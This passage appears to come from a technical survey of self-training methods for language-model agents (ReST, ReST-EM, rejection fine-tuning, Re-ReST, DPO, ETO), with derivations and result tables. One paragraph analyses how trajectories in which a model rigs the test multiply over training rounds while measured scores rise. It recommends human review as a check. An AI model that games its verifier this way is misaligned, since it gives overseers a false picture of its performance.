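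ReST has two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the current model translates every source sentence many times, the reward model scores the translations, and the trainer adds them to the original human translations. In an Improve step, the trainer fine-tunes the model on the translations that score above a threshold $\tau$. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step and reuse its data, with thresholds that rise through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Sampling takes the most compute, and reusing the data means doing it less often. Each Improve step continues from the previous step's model at a lower learning rate, because the stricter sets are smaller and a model overfits them quickly.

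On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward out of 100 changed as follows:

| Training | Grow steps | Improve steps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 0 | 0 | 70.9 |
| Own translations added, no filter | 1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| Own translations, rising thresholds | 1 | 4 | 77.8 |
| Own translations, rising thresholds | 2 | 3 | 83.1 |

The second row fits the earlier argument that whatever a model learns from its own attempts comes from the filter. A second Grow step added 5.3 points on this dataset but only 0.8 on another.

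The reward kept rising with that second Grow step, but human raters gave the best ratings after only one. They still preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it was trained to score, so that later rounds increasingly fit its mistakes. They suggest retraining it between Grow steps on human ratings of the newest outputs.

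A rising threshold carries a further risk for agents. In an environment with some randomness, a strict threshold favours gambles over reliable methods. Gulcehre and colleagues mention this risk but did not face it, because the same translation always gets the same score. Suppose one way of shopping always scores 0.8, while another scores 1.0 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only attempts that used the second method, although that method scores 0.3 on average.

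### ReST-EM: the loop as expectation-maximisation

When the verifier gives only 0 or 1, every threshold between them selects the same attempts, so repeated Improve steps have no purpose. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for this case. They named their version ReST-EM after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case the solution that leads to success.

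Take a task $u$ that the model answers in one go, so that a trajectory $e$ is simply a written solution. The success rate on the task is $\sum_e \pi_\theta(e \mid u) R(e)$, a sum over far too many solutions to compute. Now take any distribution $q$ that puts all its probability on correct solutions. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

$$\log \sum_e \pi_\theta(e \mid u)\, R(e) \;\geq\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

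The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from $q$, which is zero only when they are identical. The algorithm raises the bound in two alternating steps:

- In the E-step, it holds the policy fixed and picks the best $q$, which is $q(e \mid u) \propto R(e)\,\pi_\theta(e \mid u)$. To draw from this distribution, the trainer samples solutions from the model and throws away the wrong ones.
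- In the M-step, it holds $q$ fixed and picks the policy closest to it, which means maximising $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u)]$. This is SFT on the solutions that remain.

The E-step makes the two sides of the inequality equal, and the M-step can only raise the right-hand side. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit at each step, the average log success rate on the training tasks therefore cannot fall from one round to the next, but this guarantee does not extend to new tasks.

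It also implies that a model that copied $q$ exactly would need only one round. Every solution in the kept set is correct, so after one perfect M-step the model would solve every training problem it had solved at least once. The toy shopping agent needs many rounds because its purchases depend partly on luck, so no choice of query can make every attempt succeed. On mathematics and code, later rounds can help only because the model fits the data imperfectly and generalises, for example by solving problems in the second round that it failed in the first.

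Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem for mathematics and 64 for code, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. In the method's derivation, $q$ sums to one for each task, so every task carries the same weight, and the cap brings the method closer to this. With 32 attempts per problem and no cap, a problem with a 90% success rate would contribute nine times as many solutions as one with a 10% success rate. The cap reduces this to about three times as many.

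Each round of ReST-EM also fine-tunes the original base model again instead of continuing from the last round's model, so what the model has learned carries over only through the data. In a direct comparison, models trained either way scored about the same on the coding problems used for training, but those restarted from the base model did much better on HumanEval, a separate coding test. This supports the choice CUA-Master's developers made for computer-use agents.

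| | STaR | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | One, plus a retry with a hint after a failure | Many samples | 32 or 64 samples |
| Attempts kept | Those with the right answer | Those above a rising threshold | Those that pass, up to 10 per task |
| Human solutions in the training set | Only as examples in the prompt | Yes | Only as examples in the prompt |
| Model fine-tuned each round | The original | The latest | The original |

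RFT as Yuan and colleagues ran it is close to a single round of ReST-EM, with the human solutions mixed in.

### Own solutions against human ones

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. On both, models trained on their own solutions clearly beat models trained on human-written ones. The larger models gained slightly more. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a small model and 6.3 for the largest, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4. Yuan and colleagues saw the opposite on GSM8K, where the largest model gained nothing, perhaps because a strong model has more left to learn on harder problems.

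The comparison favours self-training because each problem has up to ten model solutions but usually only one human solution. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution for each, either the human solution or a randomly chosen model solution. Training on the model's own solutions still gave better results. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written itself.

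The small PaLM 2 model did even better when trained on the largest model's solutions instead of its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. These results show that self-training can outperform training on human-written solutions, but not that a model's own solutions are the best data to train it on.

Further rounds of training improved scores on MATH but lowered them on APPS. The largest model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. When Singh and colleagues spent the same sampling budget on a single round, taking three times as many solutions from the base model, the score was 40.3%. The margin is small, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure the variation. In another experiment, a model trained on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the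 second lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests overfitting on a set less than a third the size of MATH.

### Self-training for agents

In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an agent that answers questions by searching the web, using the loop of thoughts and actions that Yao and colleagues had proposed. In each round, the agent worked through the same 2,000 questions without answer labels. A language model ranked the candidates for each step, and training used the steps it preferred, whether or not the final answer was right. On Bamboogle, a test of 125 questions that require combining two facts, the large PaLM 2 model rose from 70.3% to 74.0% after one round and 76.1% after two, a total gain of about seven questions. The team also trained much smaller models on the large model's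 trajectories and found that the quality of this data mattered more than the quantity.

Training without labels works less well when the agent rarely succeeds. Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a code-hosting service. Their agent, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 chat model, completed 58 tasks, or 7.14%. An agent that stops immediately and answers "N/A" scores 4.68%.

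Their filter discarded attempts in which the model declared the task impossible, gave no answer or caused an error. It kept 58 trajectories, of which only 25 were successes, and discarded the other 33 successful attempts. Fine-tuning on individual steps from this set still raised the score to 8.87%. Adding examples in which the model had invented both the task and the web pages raised it to 9.36%, but training on the invented examples alone lowered it to 6.16%.

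Patel and colleagues describe the best result as a 31% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is 2.2 points, or 18 tasks. They collected the training trajectories on the same 812 tasks that they used for the test, so although they did not use the answers, the experiment does not show how the agent would do on new tasks. A second round, without the invented tasks, scored 8.37%, solving four fewer tasks than the first. The difference could be chance, but the data had also become worse, because a higher share of the now larger set of trajectories were failures.

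*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses reliable feedback from the environment, such as unit test results, to correct failed attempts. The agent tries each training task three times. When an attempt fails, a second model, the reflector, reads the attempt and the feedback and writes a corrected version, which is added to the training set if it passes. The reflector starts from the same base model as the agent, so no stronger model is involved. It first trains on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. After training, the agent works without the reflector.

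| Benchmark | Agent | Before training | Self-training | With reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 30.0 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Llama-2-7B | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | CodeLlama-13B | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Dou and colleagues report their gains as percentages, but the figures are differences in percentage points. Self-training added 7.6 points on HotpotQA and 28.4 on ALFWorld, and the reflector added another 2.0 and 14.1. The 2-point gain is weak evidence because it amounts to only 10 questions on a test of 500.

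The reflector helped most where the agent succeeded least often. On ALFWorld, the agent's own attempts solved only 11.2% of the training tasks, and the reflector raised this to 48.0%. On HotpotQA, the share rose from 37.1% to 50.8%. Dou and colleagues also tried increasing the attempts per HotpotQA question to six. This solved more of the training questions, but test accuracy levelled off below what the agent reached with the reflector.

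Corrected attempts share some of the weakness of STaR's hints. A failed search of a kitchen may reveal which drawer holds the knife, and the reflector can then write a trajectory that goes straight to it. An agent trained on this trajectory learns to guess the location instead of searching. Dou and colleagues did not test for this, but the ALFWorld results, which come from rooms the agent had not seen, suggest it was not a serious problem there.

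They also compared self-training with training on demonstrations, which helped this agent more even with fewer examples. Llama-2-13B reached 32.2% on HotpotQA after fine-tuning on 500 trajectories from GPT-4, compared with 27.6% after fine-tuning on about 2,000 of its own successes. Training on both gave 34.2%, and adding the reflector raised that to 35.8%.

### Why later rounds stop helping

Part of the slowdown comes from the method itself. The gain from a round depends on how much the agent's choices vary in their chances of success, and each round reduces that variation by making poor choices rarer. In the toy task, the gains from successive rounds are 0.10, 0.06, 0.026 and 0.009. With a fixed set of tasks, the only problems left are eventually those the model almost always solves and those it never solves.

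Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied how models change over these rounds. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of short programming problems. The first round was SFT on the datasets' own solutions. In up to four more rounds, each model sampled 50 answers per problem and was trained on the correct ones. The largest gain was 12.3 points, for LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, while no model gained more than 2.4 points on the programming problems. Accuracy generally levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds.

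Wu and colleagues then tested whether the later models could do anything new. For Mistral-7B, they collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that self-training mostly teaches a model to choose the right answer from among those it could already produce.

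The evidence for this conclusion is stronger in some tasks than in others. On five-option questions, 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, so success there means little. A mathematics solution can also reach the right number by faulty steps. The result also held for programs, where passing the tests by accident is harder. The toy task is consistent with it too, since repetition there makes a good query more frequent without improving it. Making an occasional success dependable is still an improvement for an agent that gets only one try.

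Diversity fell over successive rounds. Wu and colleagues measured it by counting distinct word sequences, comparing the meanings of sampled answers and, on GSM8K, counting distinct equations. All three measures declined, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Limited sampling can cause this even though the verifier treats all correct solutions alike and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. A method that accounts for 2% of a model's correct solutions to a problem has an 82% chance of being absent from a set of ten, and training on that set makes the method rarer still.

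Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k at every $k$ they tried. This seems to be the opposite result, but pass@k can rise while diversity falls, as long as each attempt is more likely to succeed. The improvement in their tests was usually largest at $k = 1$ and shrank as $k$ grew, as you would expect if the model had become more accurate and less varied. Lower diversity still matters because the next round of training depends on attempts that differ.

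The two groups also found different side effects. Wu and colleagues found that after several rounds of training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B did worse on algebra problems from MATH, and the gap between easy and hard problems widened. Singh and colleagues saw gains on related tests and no serious losses on a broad set of reasoning tasks. Their models were much stronger, but the starting point of each round may also explain the difference. Wu and colleagues continued from the latest model, while Singh and colleagues went back to the base model.

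Filter errors compound over repeated rounds and, unlike lost diversity, can turn improvement into decline. In the earlier example of a model that rigs the test in 1% of attempts, cheats made up about 3% of the kept set after one round. If honest attempts still succeed 30% of the time and the model exactly reproduces the mix of attempts it was trained on, that share rises to 10% after two rounds, 27% after three and 55% after four, while the measured score keeps rising. Human ratings of ReST's translations show a milder form of this problem, in which the reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. A trainer who runs several rounds therefore needs a check that the filter does not use, such as having people read a sample of trajectories.

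Most remedies change what the agent attempts. The simplest is to add new tasks, if the trainer has them and can verify the results. Another is to change where attempts begin. *ReST-RL* (2025) selects promising beginnings from earlier attempts and has the model continue from them, so that it practises the later part of a problem without starting over each time. The model samples new continuations rather than imitating the old ones, and learns from them by GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that also uses the failures. On several coding benchmarks, this did better than both ordinary GRPO and a version of ReST that trains on preference pairs.

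## Direct preference optimisation on pairs of successful and failed trajectories

RFT and ReST-style self-training discard failed attempts, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on them too. The trainer takes two trajectories for the same task, marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen trajectory relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method to train language models on people's preferences between two answers. For agents, an outcome verifier usually replaces the human judges.

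### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from a reinforcement-learning problem. Let $r(u,e)$ be the reward for trajectory $e$ on task $u$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. The aim is a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u)}\big[r(u,e)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

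The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the derivation of ReST-EM. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

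Suppose for now that the policy can give each whole trajectory any probability it likes. The objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(u) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid u)\big), \qquad \pi^*(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies each trajectory's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(u)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(u)$, because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. The formula therefore does not yet give a way to train a model.

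The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

A trajectory's reward is therefore a measure of how much more probable the trajectory is under the best policy than under the reference policy, plus a constant for the task.

Preferences enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that trajectory $e_w$ beats trajectory $e_l$ as

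$$p(e_w \succ e_l \mid u) = \sigma\big(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Equal rewards give each trajectory a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance. Only the difference counts, so the unknown $\beta \log Z(u)$ cancels as long as both trajectories belong to the same task. Substituting the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, for $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

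$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u, e_w, e_l)} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)} \right) \right]$$

The trainer can minimise this loss on a fixed set of pairs, much as in SFT. DPO uses no separate reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that using the reference policy implicitly penalises the model for moving away from it.

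### Why the environment drops out

Let $P_\theta(e \mid u)$ be the probability of a whole trajectory, including the environment's responses, and let $h_j$ be everything that came before action $a_j$. The responses' probabilities are the same under both policies, so, as noted at the start, they cancel in the ratio:

$$\log \frac{P_\theta(e \mid u)}{P_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

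The trainer needs no model of the environment and can use the same mask as in SFT to sum log-probabilities over only the agent's own tokens.

This makes the loss easy to compute, but the derivation is still not exact. The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can set the probability of each whole trajectory, whereas an agent controls only its actions. In the toy shopping task, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for success, purchases after a good query would succeed about 80% of the time under the formula. They actually succeed 60% of the time, and the agent cannot change this rate through its choice of query.

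Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. If the penalty applies to each action separately, the best policy has a different normalising constant in every state. Two trajectories visit different states once they diverge, so these constants no longer cancel. Shi and colleagues instead penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each state-action pair, which requires only one constant. That constant cancels only between trajectories of equal length, so they also normalise for length. Otherwise, the loss has a bias that grows with the difference in length.

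Their loss gives step $t$ of a $T$-step trajectory, counting from zero, the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first action has a weight of 1 and the last about 0.06. Shi and colleagues report better results with this loss than with ordinary DPO in three agent environments. They also concede that no loss can optimise the reinforcement-learning objective exactly in every multi-turn environment, and describe theirs as a good approximation.

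### What the gradient and beta do

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how each pair changes the model. Write $\hat r_\theta(e) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(e \mid u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\big)$ for the reward that the current policy implies. Then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(e_l) - \hat r_\theta(e_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)\big) \Big]$$

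The last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen trajectory up and that of the rejected one down. The factor before it sets the pair's weight, which starts at one half, when the policy and the reference are identical, and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model degenerate.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further before the weight shrinks. The model's implied preference for the chosen trajectory reaches 90% when the two log-ratios differ by $\log 9 / \beta$, which is about 2.2 for $\beta = 1$ and 22 for $\beta = 0.1$. A difference of 22 means that the probability of the chosen trajectory relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the two trajectories contain 500 of the agent's tokens between them, an average change of about 4.5% in each token's probability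 is enough to produce this growth.

### The toy task with pairs

In the toy task, 100 attempts yield on average 40 successes and 60 failures. Matching every success with every failure gives 2,400 pairs:

| Query in the chosen attempt | Query in the rejected attempt | Pairs | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 30 × 20 = 600 | None |
| Good | Bad | 30 × 40 = 1,200 | Favours the good query |
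| Bad | Good | 10 × 20 = 200 | Favours the bad query |
| Bad | Bad | 10 × 40 = 400 | None |

In pairs with the same query, the agent did the same thing in both attempts and only the outcome of the purchase differed. The two log-ratios are therefore always equal and the gradient is zero, so the model learns nothing from these pairs. The remaining pairs favour the good query by 6 to 1.

The reference policy writes each query half the time, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta z) = 6/7$, where $z$ is the log-odds of writing a good query. This gives $z = (\log 6)/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the agent writes good queries with probability 0.857 and succeeds with probability $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.857 = 0.543$, compared with 0.50 after a round of RFT. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a good query are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million to one, and the success rate is almost exactly 0.60.

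The 6 is the ratio of the two queries' odds of success, $(0.6/0.4)/(0.2/0.8)$. RFT multiplies the odds of a good query by 3, the ratio of their success probabilities. The two ratios are close when success is rare but diverge when it is common. If the good query succeeded 90% of the time and the bad one 80%, RFT would multiply the odds by only 1.125, and DPO with $\beta = 1$ by 2.25. In this idealised setting, training on failures therefore adds most once the agent usually succeeds.

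A small $\beta$ also has a drawback. With $\beta = 0.1$, a majority of 3 to 2 is enough to make the agent choose the favoured query 98% of the time, so the size of the majority hardly matters. If the true ratio were 3 to 2 and the trainer had only five independent pairs in which the two queries differed, there would be a 32% chance that most of them favoured the worse query, and the agent would then learn to choose that query almost every time. When all the pairs agree, no finite gap minimises the loss at any $\beta$, so the gap keeps growing until the trainer ends training.

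The policy that minimises the loss also differs from the one that solves the original problem. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 1 and 0, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to write good queries about 60% of the time, not 86%. The difference comes from the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward of 1 should beat a reward of 0 in only 73% of comparisons, but the verifier's labels favour the success every time, so DPO fits a larger difference in reward than the true one. Song and colleagues' description of the loss as "directly maximizing the final reward" is only loosely true.

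### Building the pairs

A trainer with expert demonstrations can pair each one with the agent's own failed attempt at the same task, even if the agent never solves that task. However, the expert's trajectory may differ from the agent's in wording, length and format as well as in its decisions. The model can then lower the loss by favouring the expert's style, without improving its success rate.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, try to remove some of these differences. They pair a single expert action with an action the model would probably have taken at the same point. Both actions are written in the same format, which varies during training. They treat any valid action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, without running it in the environment. Skipping that step saves a lot of computation, but some rejected actions may be acceptable alternatives.

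The agent's own successes can also serve as the chosen trajectories. The two attempts then have a similar style, and the method needs no demonstrations for the tasks. But a task yields a pair only if the agent both succeeds and fails at it. With $K$ independent attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

The probability that eight attempts at a task include at least one success and one failure is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 10% or 90%, and 8% at 1% or 99%. A task with $s$ successes in $K$ attempts provides $s(K-s)$ possible pairs. Unless the trainer limits the number of pairs per task, tasks of medium difficulty therefore dominate the data, whereas the easiest tasks dominate in RFT.

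If the environment gives a graded score, the trainer can pair the best of several attempts with the worst. This yields a pair even when no attempt fully succeeds, as long as the scores differ. However, the loss doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a pair scoring 0.50 and 0.45 counts as much as one scoring 1.0 and 0. The chosen trajectory may also be poor, just better than the rejected one. When results depend partly on chance, the best and worst of many attempts tend to be the luckiest and unluckiest.

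*An Extremely Data-efficient and Generative LLM-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Recommenders* (Feng and Feng, 2024) compared two sources of chosen actions on WebShop. One agent learned from about 1,200 human trajectories, the other from 100 perfect-score trajectories produced by the starting model. For both agents, the starting model supplied the rejected action at each step. The two performed about equally well. This is encouraging for self-training, but the agent was a small model based on BERT, which dates from 2018, and the two sets of trajectories differed in size as well as source.

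### ETO, an early comparison on agents

Song and colleagues were among the first to apply DPO to language-model agents and compare it with RFT. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), starts with an agent trained by SFT on demonstrations. The agent attempts each training task once. Whichever scores higher, the attempt or the demonstration, becomes the chosen trajectory and the other becomes the rejected one; ties are discarded. DPO then runs for three passes over the pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 on WebShop and ScienceWorld and 0.5 on ALFWorld. The updated agent can attempt the same tasks in another round.

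The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average scores out of 100. "Unseen" tests contain new variations of the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
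| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an online reinforcement learning method, did slightly better than RFT on WebShop but collapsed on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training and ALFWorld's pass-or-fail reward.

ETO scored highest on every test. On WebShop, its average score was 4.3 points higher than SFT's, and the agent bought a perfectly matching product for 75 of 200 instructions, compared with 66 after SFT and 69 after RFT. In one example, the SFT agent bought a hair treatment without selecting the three-piece option and scored 0.5, while the ETO agent selected the option first and scored 1.0. On ALFWorld, ETO solved 12 more of the 140 seen tasks than SFT and 7 more of the 134 unseen ones.

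The largest gain was 12 points, on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The success rate on these tasks rose less, from 73.5% to 78.2%, although this measure can count an attempt as a success without full marks. RFT lowered the success rate slightly, to 71.1%. Two other models also improved on these tasks, Llama-2-13B by 11.0 points and Mistral-7B by 10.3.

A single attempt by the ETO agent scored higher than the best of ten attempts by the SFT agent. But taking the best of ten raised the SFT agent's WebShop score by only 0.7 points, so the ten attempts were probably very similar. If the attempts used for RFT were just as similar, that would help explain why RFT gained so little.

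Most of the chosen trajectories were expert demonstrations. The agent's attempt could be chosen only if it outscored the demonstration, which cannot happen on ALFWorld when the demonstration succeeds. The results therefore show that an agent's failures can help when each is paired with an expert's solution to the same task, but not that DPO works as well when the agent also has to supply the successes. No baseline gave the agent extra SFT on demonstrations of the tasks it had failed, so part of the gain may come from concentrating on those tasks rather than from the contrast with failure.

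The models are also dated. Without training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, released in 2023, solved none of the ALFWorld tasks, while GPT-4 solved about 40%. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a later open model of the same size, solves 39% of the seen tasks and 46% of the unseen ones before training. An agent that starts at that level has less to learn from demonstrations and produces more successes of its own.

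### Starting without demonstrations

Song and colleagues also tested the method without demonstrations. They had the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt the WebShop tasks at a temperature of 1.0, then built pairs by comparing the scores of its attempts at the same task.

| Training | Average WebShop score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| DPO alone | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then DPO | 51.2 |
| SFT on demonstrations, for comparison | 63.1 |

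DPO alone made the agent worse, while RFT more than doubled its score. A likely reason is that the untuned model fully succeeded on only 7.5% of the test tasks, so in many pairs both attempts were probably poor. DPO trains the model only to favour the better attempt in each pair, which can happen by making the rejected attempt less likely without making any good attempt more likely. RFT directly raises the probability of the good attempts.

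Chen and Yuille observed a more extreme failure with newer models. When they skipped SFT and went straight to preference training, accuracy on a tool-use test fell to zero for both models, because the models no longer wrote actions in a format the test could parse. The two experiments suggest that an agent should first learn to produce reasonable attempts by imitation, and only then train on pairs. The benefit of the second stage is less certain, since the 2.8-point gain in Song and colleagues' test came from one small model and 200 test tasks.

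### Decline in later rounds

Repeating ETO soon stopped helping. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds and began to fall in the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than it had after SFT. The main results use the best number of rounds for each environment, so they may be slightly too high if the researchers chose the number of rounds after seeing the test scores.

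Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The demonstrations and training tasks stay the same, so each round produces similar pairs, and the agent learns the peculiarities of those pairs instead of anything general. They think ALFWorld's pass-or-fail scores make the overfitting worse.

Two features of the procedure may add to the problem. As the agent improves, more attempts end in ties, which leaves fewer pairs for the next round. Each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not its total drift. Repeated RFT on a fixed set of tasks also levels off, but an agent that keeps copying its own successes should be less likely to fall below its starting point.

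Later rounds of training do not always hurt performance. Chen and Yuille sampled new mistakes from the model before each of five rounds. Their 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit, while their 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round and then mostly held steady.

### The comparison on newer models

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* repeats the comparison of SFT, RFT and ETO with two Qwen2.5 models, demonstrations from GPT-4o and three training runs per method. Chen and Yuille compare ETO with SFT, but not with RFT, on the newer Qwen3.5 models. Their tests include τ-bench retail, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated customer. *AgentGym* (2024) trains one agent on many environments at once, using the older Llama-2-7B, and compares DPO with four rounds of imitating successes.

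| Study | Model | Test | SFT | Imitating own successes | DPO on trajectory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 56.6 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| | | ALFWorld, unseen | 58.0 | 61.0 | 66.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 60.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| | | ALFWorld, unseen | 73.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Chen and Yuille | Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench retail | 20.4 | – | 32.6 |
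| | Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench retail | 21.7 | – | 20.9 |
| *AgentGym* | Llama-2-7B | WebShop | 66.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| | | ALFWorld | 77.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| | | BabyAI (grid world) | 69.3 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| | | TextCraft (crafting game) | 44.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |

With the Qwen2.5 models, the methods rank in the same order that Song and colleagues found, but the differences are smaller. Averaged over all tests, including one on writing database queries, ETO beat RFT by 1.6 points with the smaller model and 1.3 with the larger. Most of this lead comes from ALFWorld. On WebShop, ETO made slightly fewer perfect purchases than RFT with both models, though the gaps are well within the variation between runs.

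ETO clearly beat SFT with the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models. With the 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, its average was slightly below that of SFT, and the standard deviation across three runs was 11.8 points. Chen and Yuille attribute the variation to comparing full trajectories, although the smaller models varied by only about 2 points. On a tool-use test, ETO raised the largest model's score from 78.5% to 92.5%, but SFT on the same demonstrations in several formats reached 92.2% without using failed trajectories.

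In *AgentGym*, DPO scored below imitation on all four tests. The paper suggests that preference training is harder when one agent has to learn many kinds of task. Another explanation is that the agent practised on more tasks than the demonstrations covered, so it learned new solutions from its successes. When practice was restricted to the tasks with demonstrations, imitating successes added only 1.4 to 5.0 points to the SFT scores, compared with 10.5 to 21.0 with the wider set. In ETO, the agent attempted only tasks for which it already had an expert's solution. It could learn little from its successes, while its failures showed what it had not yet learned from the demonstrations. RFT may therefore be weakest in the setting where ETO looked best.

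Developers can also use RFT and DPO in sequence. *EvoCUA* (2026), a project on computer-use agents, applied RFT to a 32-billion-parameter model and then DPO to pairs based on its failures. On OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, RFT added 3.1 points and DPO another 3.2, and a second round of both added 1.9. A 72-billion-parameter model gained 3.7, 3.0 and 1.8 points from the same stages. The researchers consider pairs of whole trajectories unsuitable for long tasks, so they compared individual steps. Another model wrote some of the chosen steps.

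These figures show that DPO can improve an agent already trained with RFT, but not that it improves the agent more than further RFT would. In a separate experiment on an early version of the 72-billion-parameter agent, three stages of RFT alone added a total of 8.1 points as the training set grew from 20,000 to a million samples.

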